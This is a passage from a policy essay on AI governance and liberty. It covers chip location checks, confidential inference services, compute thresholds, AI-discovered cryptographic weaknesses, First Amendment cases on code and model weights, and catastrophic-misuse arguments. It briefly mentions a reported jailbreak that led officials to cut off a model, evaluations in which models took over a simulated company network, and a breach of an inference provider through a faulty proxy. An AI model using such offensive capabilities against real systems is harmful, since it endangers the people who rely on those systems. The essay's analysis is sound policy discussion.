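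Chips could also report their location. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed location checks and geographic limits for the chips behind some frontier models. One way to check is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of that place. This gives the chip's approximate location without exposing what anyone typed.

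These designs collect much less data than a provider logs, and the danger comes mainly from what a government might add later. Gomes cites researcher Jai Vipra's warning that effective hardware controls would let governments monitor and shut down computing they found inconvenient, and that surveillance tools tend to be put to new uses. FlexHEG's rules would be updatable so that regulators could drop obsolete ones, but a future government could also write worse ones. Gomes therefore proposes four safeguards.

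- Several independent parties would have to approve any decision to slow a chip, revoke its license or limit where it works. No single government or company could do this alone.
- A tamper-evident log, open to independent audit, would record every license, check and penalty.
- The rules would expire unless the authorities renewed them.
- Civil-society groups would have formal seats in the oversight system, access to the logs, and a right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers.

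Requiring several approvals is better than Clipper's division of keys between two offices that answered to the same president. But it depends on rival governments running a system together, and they might all agree to act against someone none of them likes. The safeguards also limit how officials use the system more than they limit what the chips can report. A stricter design would check only data-center chips and have no ability to inspect individual requests.

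Gomes's rule about approved machines is also hard to reconcile with his defense of open weights. If the most capable models ran only on registered hardware, a user could have a copy of one and still need an authority's permission to run it. That would deny Gladstein's activist the independence she wanted from a downloaded model.

### Private processing on someone else's machine

Whether a dissident needs her own machine depends partly on trusted execution environments, hardware designed so that even the computer's owner can't see what happens inside. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how AI providers use them. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the exact code it is running. The user's app can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and auditors can compare it with fingerprints of the published source code. The app then encrypts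 the prompt so that only the code inside the protected machine can read it. The user has to trust the chip's maker and the code, but she no longer has to rely on the provider's promise to delete her data.

In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026), the security engineer and journalist Micah Lee recommends Maple, which already sells access to open-weight models running on such hardware. Its $20-a-month plan includes a desktop agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and other models that most people could never run at home. Maple also accepts Bitcoin, so a careful user might avoid giving her name.

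Maple shows that a person can use a hosted model in private, but it doesn't refute Gladstein, because the models it hosts are open-weight. OpenAI began testing a private service for closed models on November 25 with a small group of business customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The company says that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing on isolated hardware, where it cannot read them. It has not yet announced a price. If OpenAI offered the service to individuals and it worked, open weights would no longer be the only private option.

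Events in November also gave dissidents reason to be careful with protected hardware. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other providers, then disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala, which runs only protected hardware. Miller explains that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got past a faulty proxy at another such provider, NEAR AI, reached a control function that the company had left without a password, and ran malicious code.

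The protected hardware did not fail in either case, but a user's plans could still have leaked. The Venice service had a subtler flaw. The key used to encrypt each answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the message, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed this. He knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services.

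A laptop at home has its own weaknesses, and many activists are worse at securing computers than a specialist company. Still, someone whose life depends on secrecy can trust fewer strangers if she runs a model locally. For most other people, protected hosting may already be private enough.

Protected hosting helps people worried about privacy more than people worried about concentrated power. A provider that can't read its customers' prompts has few conversations to hand over, but a government can still order it to close an account or shut down. A rule requiring every provider to keep readable logs would be worse for privacy, because it would outlaw protected hosting. This rule would be closer to key escrow than any other possible AI control.

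### Models small enough to escape the rules

A control that covers only frontier models may not affect a dissident's local model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which it presumes to be especially capable. Gomes notes that many models small enough to run on ordinary hardware may fall below that threshold. Compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models for home use, with instructions for running them, were available soon after the family's release in February 2026.

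The privacy argument against a frontier control is weak if the law leaves such models unrestricted and they are good enough for private work. They may be good enough to translate testimony or draft a leaflet, and by May 2026 people could run a simple chatbot entirely on an iPhone. But Gladstein admits that phone-sized models can't yet run the personal agents activists want, and models that fit on home computers can trail the frontier by up to a year.

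A fixed threshold may also eventually cover models that people can run at home. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 30 billion weights, which can run on a good home computer once compressed, would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 36 trillion fragments. That is roughly a third below the European threshold. Models above that threshold can still be published, but their developers have duties such as assessing and reducing risks. A ban at the same threshold would soon restrict which models people could run at home.

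### Weaknesses in the cryptography everyone uses

A dissident who plans a protest on her own laptop still relies on encryption to send the plan to other people. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public.

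Anthropic and OpenAI had first told the US government about the encryption flaws their models found, and had consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had made such discoveries and said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

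The case for keeping the details secret is strong. A single software update cannot fix a flaw in the mathematics, because everyone who uses the affected method has to replace it. The replacements are "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. If the companies published their techniques now, attackers could use them while banks, hospitals and messaging services were still switching. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the most warning, don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027.

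Zimmermann's promise of protection even from the NSA depended on sound ciphers. Some people at two companies and in one government now know where widely used cryptography is unsound, and their secrecy leaves everyone else unable to tell whether their own messages rely on the flawed methods. No public evidence suggests that anyone has used the weaknesses to read messages. But the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and users in other countries can't hold it to account. If the flaws allow decryption, switching methods next year will not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Forward secrecy would not help either if the flaw lay in the method that created the keys.

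Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in Fortune on December 4 that discoveries like these require careful disclosure but not slower research. She wrote that nobody can assume they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports her argument because a third team could do the same. A pause by American researchers would then leave defenders with less warning while hostile governments kept looking.

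The companies cite Goldwasser to defend their own testing. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. University cryptographers test ciphers by attacking them, so the safeguards could slow the research that she wants to protect and leave more of it to the two companies. Vetted access for outside cryptographers would reduce this problem, but it would add another identity check.

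Publishing the weights of the models that found the flaws would end the companies' exclusive hold on this ability, but it would also help attackers before most people had switched to the new methods. Someone who cares only about privacy therefore has a reason to let a few people keep this knowledge to themselves for a while. That reason weakens as systems switch, and will then apply mainly to old messages that somebody has kept.

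## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

A university cryptographer who found the same flaws as Anthropic and OpenAI could write a paper about them, and the US government would have great trouble stopping her. An order not to publish would be a prior restraint, which American courts very rarely allow for scientific work. In 1979 a federal judge forbade a magazine, The Progressive, to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had published much the same information. If the cryptographer wanted to publish the weights of a model that could find such flaws by itself, she could be much less sure that a court would protect her.

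Judges can strike down a law that violates the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, even if the law is popular. The Constitution does not forbid a few companies from holding most of a powerful technology, so people who object that an AI control concentrates power usually have to persuade politicians, unless the control also restricts speech.

Opponents of the encryption controls had a similar problem, because most of them cared about privacy but the export rules did not involve searching homes or opening mail. Courts also almost never reviewed export decisions. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), about the only way for a would-be exporter to get a hearing was to claim that the government had violated a constitutional right. Three men did this by arguing that an encryption program is speech.

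### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included source code for several ciphers. Officials let him export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington assumed that the disk was speech but still ruled against Karn, because the government was trying to keep foreigners from using the ciphers, not to suppress ideas about them. An appeals court sent the case back the next year, after control over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, without ruling on Karn's free-speech claim.

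Daniel Bernstein wrote a cipher called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The rules restricted encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse. Snuffle's source code, which filled fewer than four pages, showed how to build a cipher around such a function. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a license to publish the code, a paper explaining the method, and even a set of instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, the department dropped its claim that the paper needed a license.

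In May 1999 Bernstein won, 2–1, in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The majority opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), relies on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and other programmers can read it. A computer can't run it until another program translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

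The government replied that source code also controls computers. The majority ruled that this function did not remove the protection the ideas would otherwise have. The judges pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this shouldn't let the government censor what people say aloud. They took no position on object code because they had no evidence that cryptographers used it to communicate.

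Judge Betty Fletcher ended her opinion by observing that people had come to depend on phones and email that others could easily intercept, and that encryption might restore some of the privacy they had lost. She reasoned that government efforts to hold back cryptography might therefore affect everyone's rights, including the right to speak anonymously and the protection against unreasonable searches, but she did not decide those questions. Bernstein won because he had a right to publish, though the public's privacy gave his case wider importance.

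On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor and voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed its rules, so the court sent the case back without rehearing it. Some later accounts describe a settlement, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein kept fighting the new rules until July 2003, when a judge found that he had no standing to sue.

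Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code but might need a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a unanimous Sixth Circuit panel held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

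The judges thought that courts should consider what a program does when deciding how far the government may restrict it. They pointed to intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, a much harder test, requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. They then sent the case back to a lower court to consider the relaxed rules. Their holding on source code is still the law in Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee.

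An ACLU lawyer in Ohio called the Junger decision a great day for Americans who believe in "privacy and intellectual freedom", according to the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. Privacy advocates had sought privacy by defending a programmer's right to publish. But none of the three lawsuits ended with a final order against the export rules. The government relaxed the rules itself, which software companies had wanted as much as civil libertarians had.

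### Whether weights express anything

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that these cases do not help people who publish weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand by reading. People use them mainly to make a computer produce answers. Rozenshtein grants that the boundary between speech and function is unclear but thinks weights are well on the functional side, like object code.

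He also answers researchers who say they learn a lot by examining weights, quoting the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a newly invented padlock. The best way to explain how the padlock works might be to hand it over and let people take it apart, but that doesn't make it speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so if conveying information were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover everything.

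Rozenshtein acknowledges that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using AI models, just as the government can't ban a video game because it consists of object code. He thinks this is unlikely because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. But he wrote two years before the government cut off access to a hosted model. If the government restricted both hosted and open models at a given level of ability, users would have a much better claim.

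The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reached almost the opposite conclusion.

1. The text that developers use to train a language model is speech.
2. Developers choose and weight this text so that the model represents the world in the way they want.
3. Courts protect such choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a company expresses itself when it curates other people's posts, even if algorithms do the sorting.
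4. No existing rule removes the protection when developers encode the text as weights.
5. So laws aimed at the weights of language models must pass strict scrutiny.

Paradis does not think it matters that people can't read weights. Nobody can read the etched surface of a CD either, and courts protect music even though it has no literal meaning. He points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. China's government audits models' training data and answers to make sure they express approved ideas, which is good evidence that at least one government treats models as carrying a viewpoint.

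The comparison with a CD is not very convincing, because a CD player plays back the song the musicians recorded, whereas a language model writes sentences that may appear nowhere in its training data and may contradict each other. Paradis acknowledges the difference but knows of no legal rule that makes it matter. His point about editorial choices is stronger, especially against a law meant to control a model's political slant.

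But a government worried about hacking doesn't care which texts a developer preferred. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, argues that the law may restrict weights because of what they do. Courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, the federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs.

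Rozenshtein would protect a model's source code but not its weights. Paradis would give the weights the strongest protection and the algorithms that run them much less, because he regards algorithms as instructions. If courts agreed with Paradis, a government could restrict the software more easily than the weights. Restricting the software would be of little use against a particular model, though, because the same few programs run many open models.

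Even under strict scrutiny, not every control would be unconstitutional. Paradis notes that the government has sometimes passed the test in national security cases. A law that covered only models able to help someone make a biological weapon would have a better chance of surviving than one that covered every model above a certain size.

### The right to read what a model writes

Other lawyers start with a model's answers. Salib argues that protected speech must come from a protected speaker, which a model isn't. In his view, the answers get only the weaker protection that courts give to things that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

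In *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the policy group TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold argues for stronger protection because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and judge them for themselves, and because AI companies have a right to editorial control over training data and safeguards. In a later essay, *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), he argues that protecting AI speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers a model may give.

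The right to receive ideas avoids Salib's objection because it belongs to the reader. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. An American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could make a similar argument against a ban on Chinese models. The government could reply that a hosted model would give her much the same answers. It could also cite the Court's January 2025 decision to uphold a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But the justices relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, and a model running on her own computer need not send any data there.

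Jack Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. No court has yet ruled on a law against publishing weights, so Thorlin and Rozenshtein must both argue from cases on other subjects.

### The ruling on gun-printing files

One of the closest cases involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files anyone with a 3D printer can use to make a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The company and a gun-rights group sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

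The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected this argument on February 12, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The three judges held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. They criticized the comparison with a musical score because written code can perform a task by itself and a written score can't. If the First Amendment covered purely functional code, they warned, a law against distributing ransomware would violate programmers' rights.

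The judges distinguished between whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code and whether it protects it. If the code is covered, the government has to justify restricting it, but may succeed. The company lost on coverage because it did not explain in its complaint what its files were, how people used them or what they communicated. The trial judge had invited the company to add these facts, and it had declined.

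Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, but that the result would depend on how expressive judges found the code. The Supreme Court may change the test. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the justices to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code by itself or only when there are further signs of expression. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the court requested a response in September and that the state filed one on November 25. The request suggests some interest in the case but is weak evidence of how the court would rule.

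### Applying the test to a weights file

Suppose Congress required a license to publish the weights of a capable language model, and a developer challenged the law. The developer might argue that the Third Circuit's gun case is irrelevant because weights are data, not code. That argument probably wouldn't be enough. Defense Distributed had also called its files "mere information stores," and the judges still wanted evidence that the files expressed something. They listed five factors for a court to consider.

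1. **The technical nature of the file.** A weights file is a long list of numbers that nobody can understand by reading. It is closer to object code than to source code, which counts against the developer.
2. **How people use it.** Most people load the weights into a program and ask it questions. Some researchers study the weights themselves, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that some safety research requires this. The developer could cite such work, though a skeptical judge might compare it to taking apart Kerr's padlock.
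3. **Who is communicating with whom.** In the DVD case, the judges held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech. A developer who publishes weights so that other scientists can check her results is communicating with people, at least in part.
4. **The purpose.** A gun file is for making a gun, but a language model produces language, so the developer could argue that even the model's function is expressive. The same model may also control a computer for hours while nobody reads what it writes. A law about hacking would be aimed at this second use.
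5. **What the file communicates.** The developer could argue that the weights express her decisions about what the model should say and refuse. She would have to identify those decisions, because the judges gave no weight to a general claim that the gun files had scientific, artistic and political value.

A judge who followed these steps would probably consider a weights file mostly functional but might find some releases expressive enough for the First Amendment to cover. A university group publishing weights alongside a paper would have a better case than a company publishing them to win customers. This is a problem for people who want to use free-speech arguments against concentrated power, because companies release most of the open models closest to the frontier.

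Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, the government could still win the lawsuit. If the court applied intermediate scrutiny, as the judges in the DVD case did, a rule aimed at a model's ability to attack computers would have a fair chance of surviving. But the government would need evidence that the harms are real and that the rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way", as the Sixth Circuit required in Junger's case. The government would struggle to show this if a Chinese laboratory had already published an equally capable model.

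The result could also depend on where the developer sued. OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, where the withdrawn Bernstein opinion no longer binds any judge.

### Vagle's proposal for a licensing law

Ben Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Congress could include these protections to make a licensing law easier to defend, whether or not the courts decide that weights are speech.

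The main protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Maryland required theaters to submit films to a state board before showing them, and a Baltimore theater owner refused. The Supreme Court ruled for him and set out the requirements such a system must meet, which the Ninth Circuit summarized in Bernstein's case.

- Officials may hold up publication only for a short, specified time.
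- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The censor must go to court to stop publication, and must prove that stopping it is justified.

Judges disagree about whether the last requirement applies to every licensing system. Officials also need definite standards, because applicants who depend on an official's goodwill may keep quiet to preserve it. In the 1990s, software vendors told the National Research Council that they had good reason not to criticize the export rules in public, because they depended on the officials who ran them.

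The encryption rules failed the *Freedman* tests. Officials had 90 days to decide on a license but could refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. They could refuse whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", and no court could review the refusal. A law on weights that followed *Freedman* might give an agency 60 days to compare a model with published limits on dangerous abilities. To block publication for longer, the agency would have to persuade a judge.

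The burden of proof could decide many of these cases, because nobody can yet reliably measure how much a particular release would help attackers or defenders. Whichever side bears the burden will often lose. *Freedman* places it on the government, which would usually favor the publisher, whereas the government would usually win under a rule that developers must first prove their models safe.

A film-censorship rule is harder to apply to model weights because nobody can recall them after publication. When Maryland's censors missed a deadline, some people saw the film, but the state could still try to stop later showings. If an agency missed a deadline on a dangerous model, thousands of people might have copies by the next morning. The government could reasonably ask for more time, or for an automatic delay while a judge considered classified test results. But each extension would make the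 system more like the open-ended restraints that courts have rejected.

The government can sometimes justify a prior restraint on national security grounds. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, two justices would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government did not claim this about Snuffle. It would have a better argument about a model that could design a dangerous virus, but "surely" and "immediate" are hard to prove when someone else has to misuse the model before anyone is hurt.

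Someone who agrees with Rozenshtein might ask why Congress should limit the government more than the Constitution requires. One reason is that a law without these safeguards could spend years in court and then be struck down entirely. Another is that officials can use a license to punish a developer for its public statements, which are speech whether or not weights are. Londono argues for limits on the government because of a similar danger to protected expression. Anthropic won its retaliation claim in August without having to show that Claude's weights are speech. Clay Calvert's *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026) uses the case to criticize flimsy allegations of security threats.

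The White House's current framework for testing models differs greatly from Vagle's proposal. Adam Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear even which models it covers. If the government applied it to open-weight models and kept the standard secret, a publisher could object that it had no way to know what the law required.

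Many of these safeguards resemble those that critics wanted after the June order against Anthropic. Congress could grant those by statute and repeal them in the next emergency. If the courts held that weights are speech, Congress could not repeal the safeguards that the First Amendment requires.

### Who would benefit from a victory

A would-be publisher would have the strongest claim. The Ninth Circuit stressed that Bernstein's case concerned his own right to speak, not the right of foreigners to hear him. Someone who only wants to obtain the weights could sue to assert a right to receive them, but only if a developer is willing to provide them. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore keep their weights private, and a company that now publishes its models could stop at any time.

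A court victory for publishers would not lower the cost of training a model or end the limits on chip exports. It also would not bind the Chinese government, whose draft export rules could affect most of the best open models. The dissidents abroad whom Gladstein wants to protect could not bring the case themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and its reasoning also applied to foreign citizens abroad. They would depend on an American publisher to win and then release a model they could run.

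Strong speech rights for AI companies could obstruct other remedies for concentrated power, such as a law requiring a dominant provider to serve everyone who meets published conditions. The provider could use Barthold's argument that it has a First Amendment right to editorial control. A rule about which customers it must accept would be easier to defend than one about what its model must say, but the company would have an argument against both.

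People who fear concentrated power would still gain something if publishers won. As long as some American developers wanted to release capable models, the government would find it harder to stop them, and the leading companies would have each new ability to themselves for less time. But the gain would last only while those developers kept releasing better models, whereas a sound cipher can remain useful for years even if its author never publishes again.

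## Catastrophic misuse as a threat to liberty

If courts let publishers release any model they like, somebody may eventually use one to shut down a city's hospitals or start an epidemic. The victims would lose some of their freedom, and the government would probably restrict everyone else's to prevent another attack. Supporters of AI controls can therefore answer the argument about concentration of power by arguing that wide access to dangerous AI threatens liberty more than control by a few firms and governments does.

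### What an attack takes from people

Victims of an attack lose control over what happens to them, though people usually measure the harm in money or lives. When hackers shut down a hospital, its patients can't have their operations. If a thief copies the medical records, patients lose their privacy even though no official has read anything, and the thief can blackmail them for years. Under Berlin's definition, a criminal who stops you from doing something interferes with your liberty just as a policeman would.

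A government's response to an attack can affect many more people than the attack itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who oppose most restrictions on AI, accept this in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They note that a wave of terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped bring about FBI surveillance. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects security to prevail over liberty "one crisis at a time" (*Locked Down*). He cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as a warning that hastily written laws tend to give power to the executive.

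These precedents make it likely that a catastrophe would lead to emergency powers, but they don't show that preventing catastrophes would keep governments from claiming such powers. In June 2026 American officials cut off access to Fable over a reported jailbreak, without any publicly known attack. Crises also don't always produce the controls that officials want. Days after September 11, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea the next month. Banks and online shops already depended on strong encryption, which made it hard to take away.

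### Encryption conceals and AI can act

Unlike encryption, a capable AI model can carry out part of a crime itself. A terrorist who encrypts his messages still has to buy materials, build a bomb and carry it somewhere, and the police may catch him at any of these steps. A stranger with a capable model may also be able to break into your computer, whereas his use of strong encryption doesn't make your messages easier to read.

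Hacking provides the clearest evidence. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

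*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows a similar jump. The new model solved 39 percent of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

Civil libertarians need more than their 1990s case for encryption to defend publishing a capable AI model. They could argue then that a cipher protected its user and left the police with other ways to stop a crime. Someone who wants to publish such a model has to show that it will help defenders enough to make up for what it lets attackers do. This may well be true of many models, since a model that finds security flaws can also help repair them, but the publisher has to show it for each one.

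Leicht also thinks the government lost the crypto wars because encryption was too elusive to contain, whereas frontier AI needs large data centers, a lot of capital and the government's goodwill. Officials could use the best models to watch for rival projects and stay ahead of them. If he is right, a temporary emergency control on AI could be much harder to undo than the encryption rules were.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

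In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (useful inventions), and some have been gray (inventions that do harm or bring mixed results). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, a ban on nuclear physics would have come too late, because scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered how to make them.

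Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He also considers dangers from arms races and from harmful things that millions of people do for profit, but his argument about surveillance mostly concerns weapons that individuals could use.

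1. If people keep inventing things, someone will eventually make mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use this power even if it cost them their own lives.
3. Punishment would not deter those people, and governments could not count on secrecy or limits on materials to stop them.
4. Governments could therefore prevent devastation only by watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation.
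5. Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.
6. So governments have a reason to build the system in advance.

In the system Bostrom imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. AI software examines the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that governments could monitor everyone in the world for $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. They would not need to break encryption such as PGP, because the cameras could see what people typed.

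He calls his argument one reason for governments to build it, but leaves open whether they should, all things considered. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are well known.

Each premise is open to doubt. Bostrom treats the first as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. According to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is skeptical that technology is moving in this direction and warns against relying too much on governance. The recent results on hacking give the first premise only limited support. Closing hospitals for a week would be terrible, but it would fall far short of Bostrom's definition of devastation. A pandemic could meet that definition, but a would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions from a model.

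The second premise seems safe if an attack needs only one person. Bostrom also explains why halving the number of potential attackers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Suppose that 100,000 people would use a new weapon, and that the number of attacks needed to devastate civilization could be anything from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between 50,000 and 100,000. The range from 1 to 100,000 spans five powers of ten, so the probability of this is log₁₀(2) ÷ 5, or about 6 percent.

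On the same assumptions, cutting the number of potential attackers by a factor of 1,000 would remove 60 percent of the risk. A government that takes Bostrom's scenario seriously will therefore see little value in a rule that excludes half the people who might misuse an AI model. It will want to exclude nearly everyone, which is the outcome that critics fear in the concentration argument.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because partial measures can cover many particular dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody could buy a DNA-printing machine. Howard, who opposed limits on AI development, also wanted governments to secure such machines. Bostrom adds that governments should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. If good vaccines and air filters arrive before bioweapons become easy to make, the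 world might never need the surveillance cameras.

Even if the other premises are true, building the system is dangerous in itself. Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use, and argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. But he also allows that a single superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else would meet his hypothesis's requirements.

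Few civil libertarians would accept that remedy, but the hypothesis gives them a reason to accept some milder controls. If a model made mass killing easy, frightened voters might demand something close to the freedom tag, and limiting that one model would restrict liberty far less than the tag would. But it is hard to know whether the limit would hold or whether the government would need ever more surveillance to enforce it.

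### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect the enforcement of "nonproliferation" policies to keep getting more intrusive. These policies, such as licensing and bans on open weights, limit how many people or organizations can have powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. A government can watch a few huge data centers, but if ordinary companies can train a dangerous model, it has to watch all of those companies.

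They mainly object that these policies make society brittle. If a government relies on keeping a model secret, a single theft or a cheaper training method can defeat the policy, and nobody will have prepared another defense. Dependence on a few models adds to the danger because a flaw in one affects every product built on it, just as worms spread quickly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their researchers can study them closely enough to make them safer.

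Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to deal with harm and keep functioning. Governments and companies would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay people who find and report software flaws. They would also use AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, and they would still work if a model leaked.

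The history of software offers some support. Security researchers have long had free tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find those that make it fail. Fuzzers can search on a scale no person could match, yet Narayanan and Kapoor report that these tools became central to the work of defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that earlier changes were painless. When computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

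Critics of AI controls also argue that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a ban that makes sense only if one accepts a particular forecast of catastrophe. But people who fear catastrophe could reply that leaving a company alone means accepting its own controversial belief that its model is safe. If the company publishes a model that nobody can withdraw, it exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, including people who had good reasons to object.

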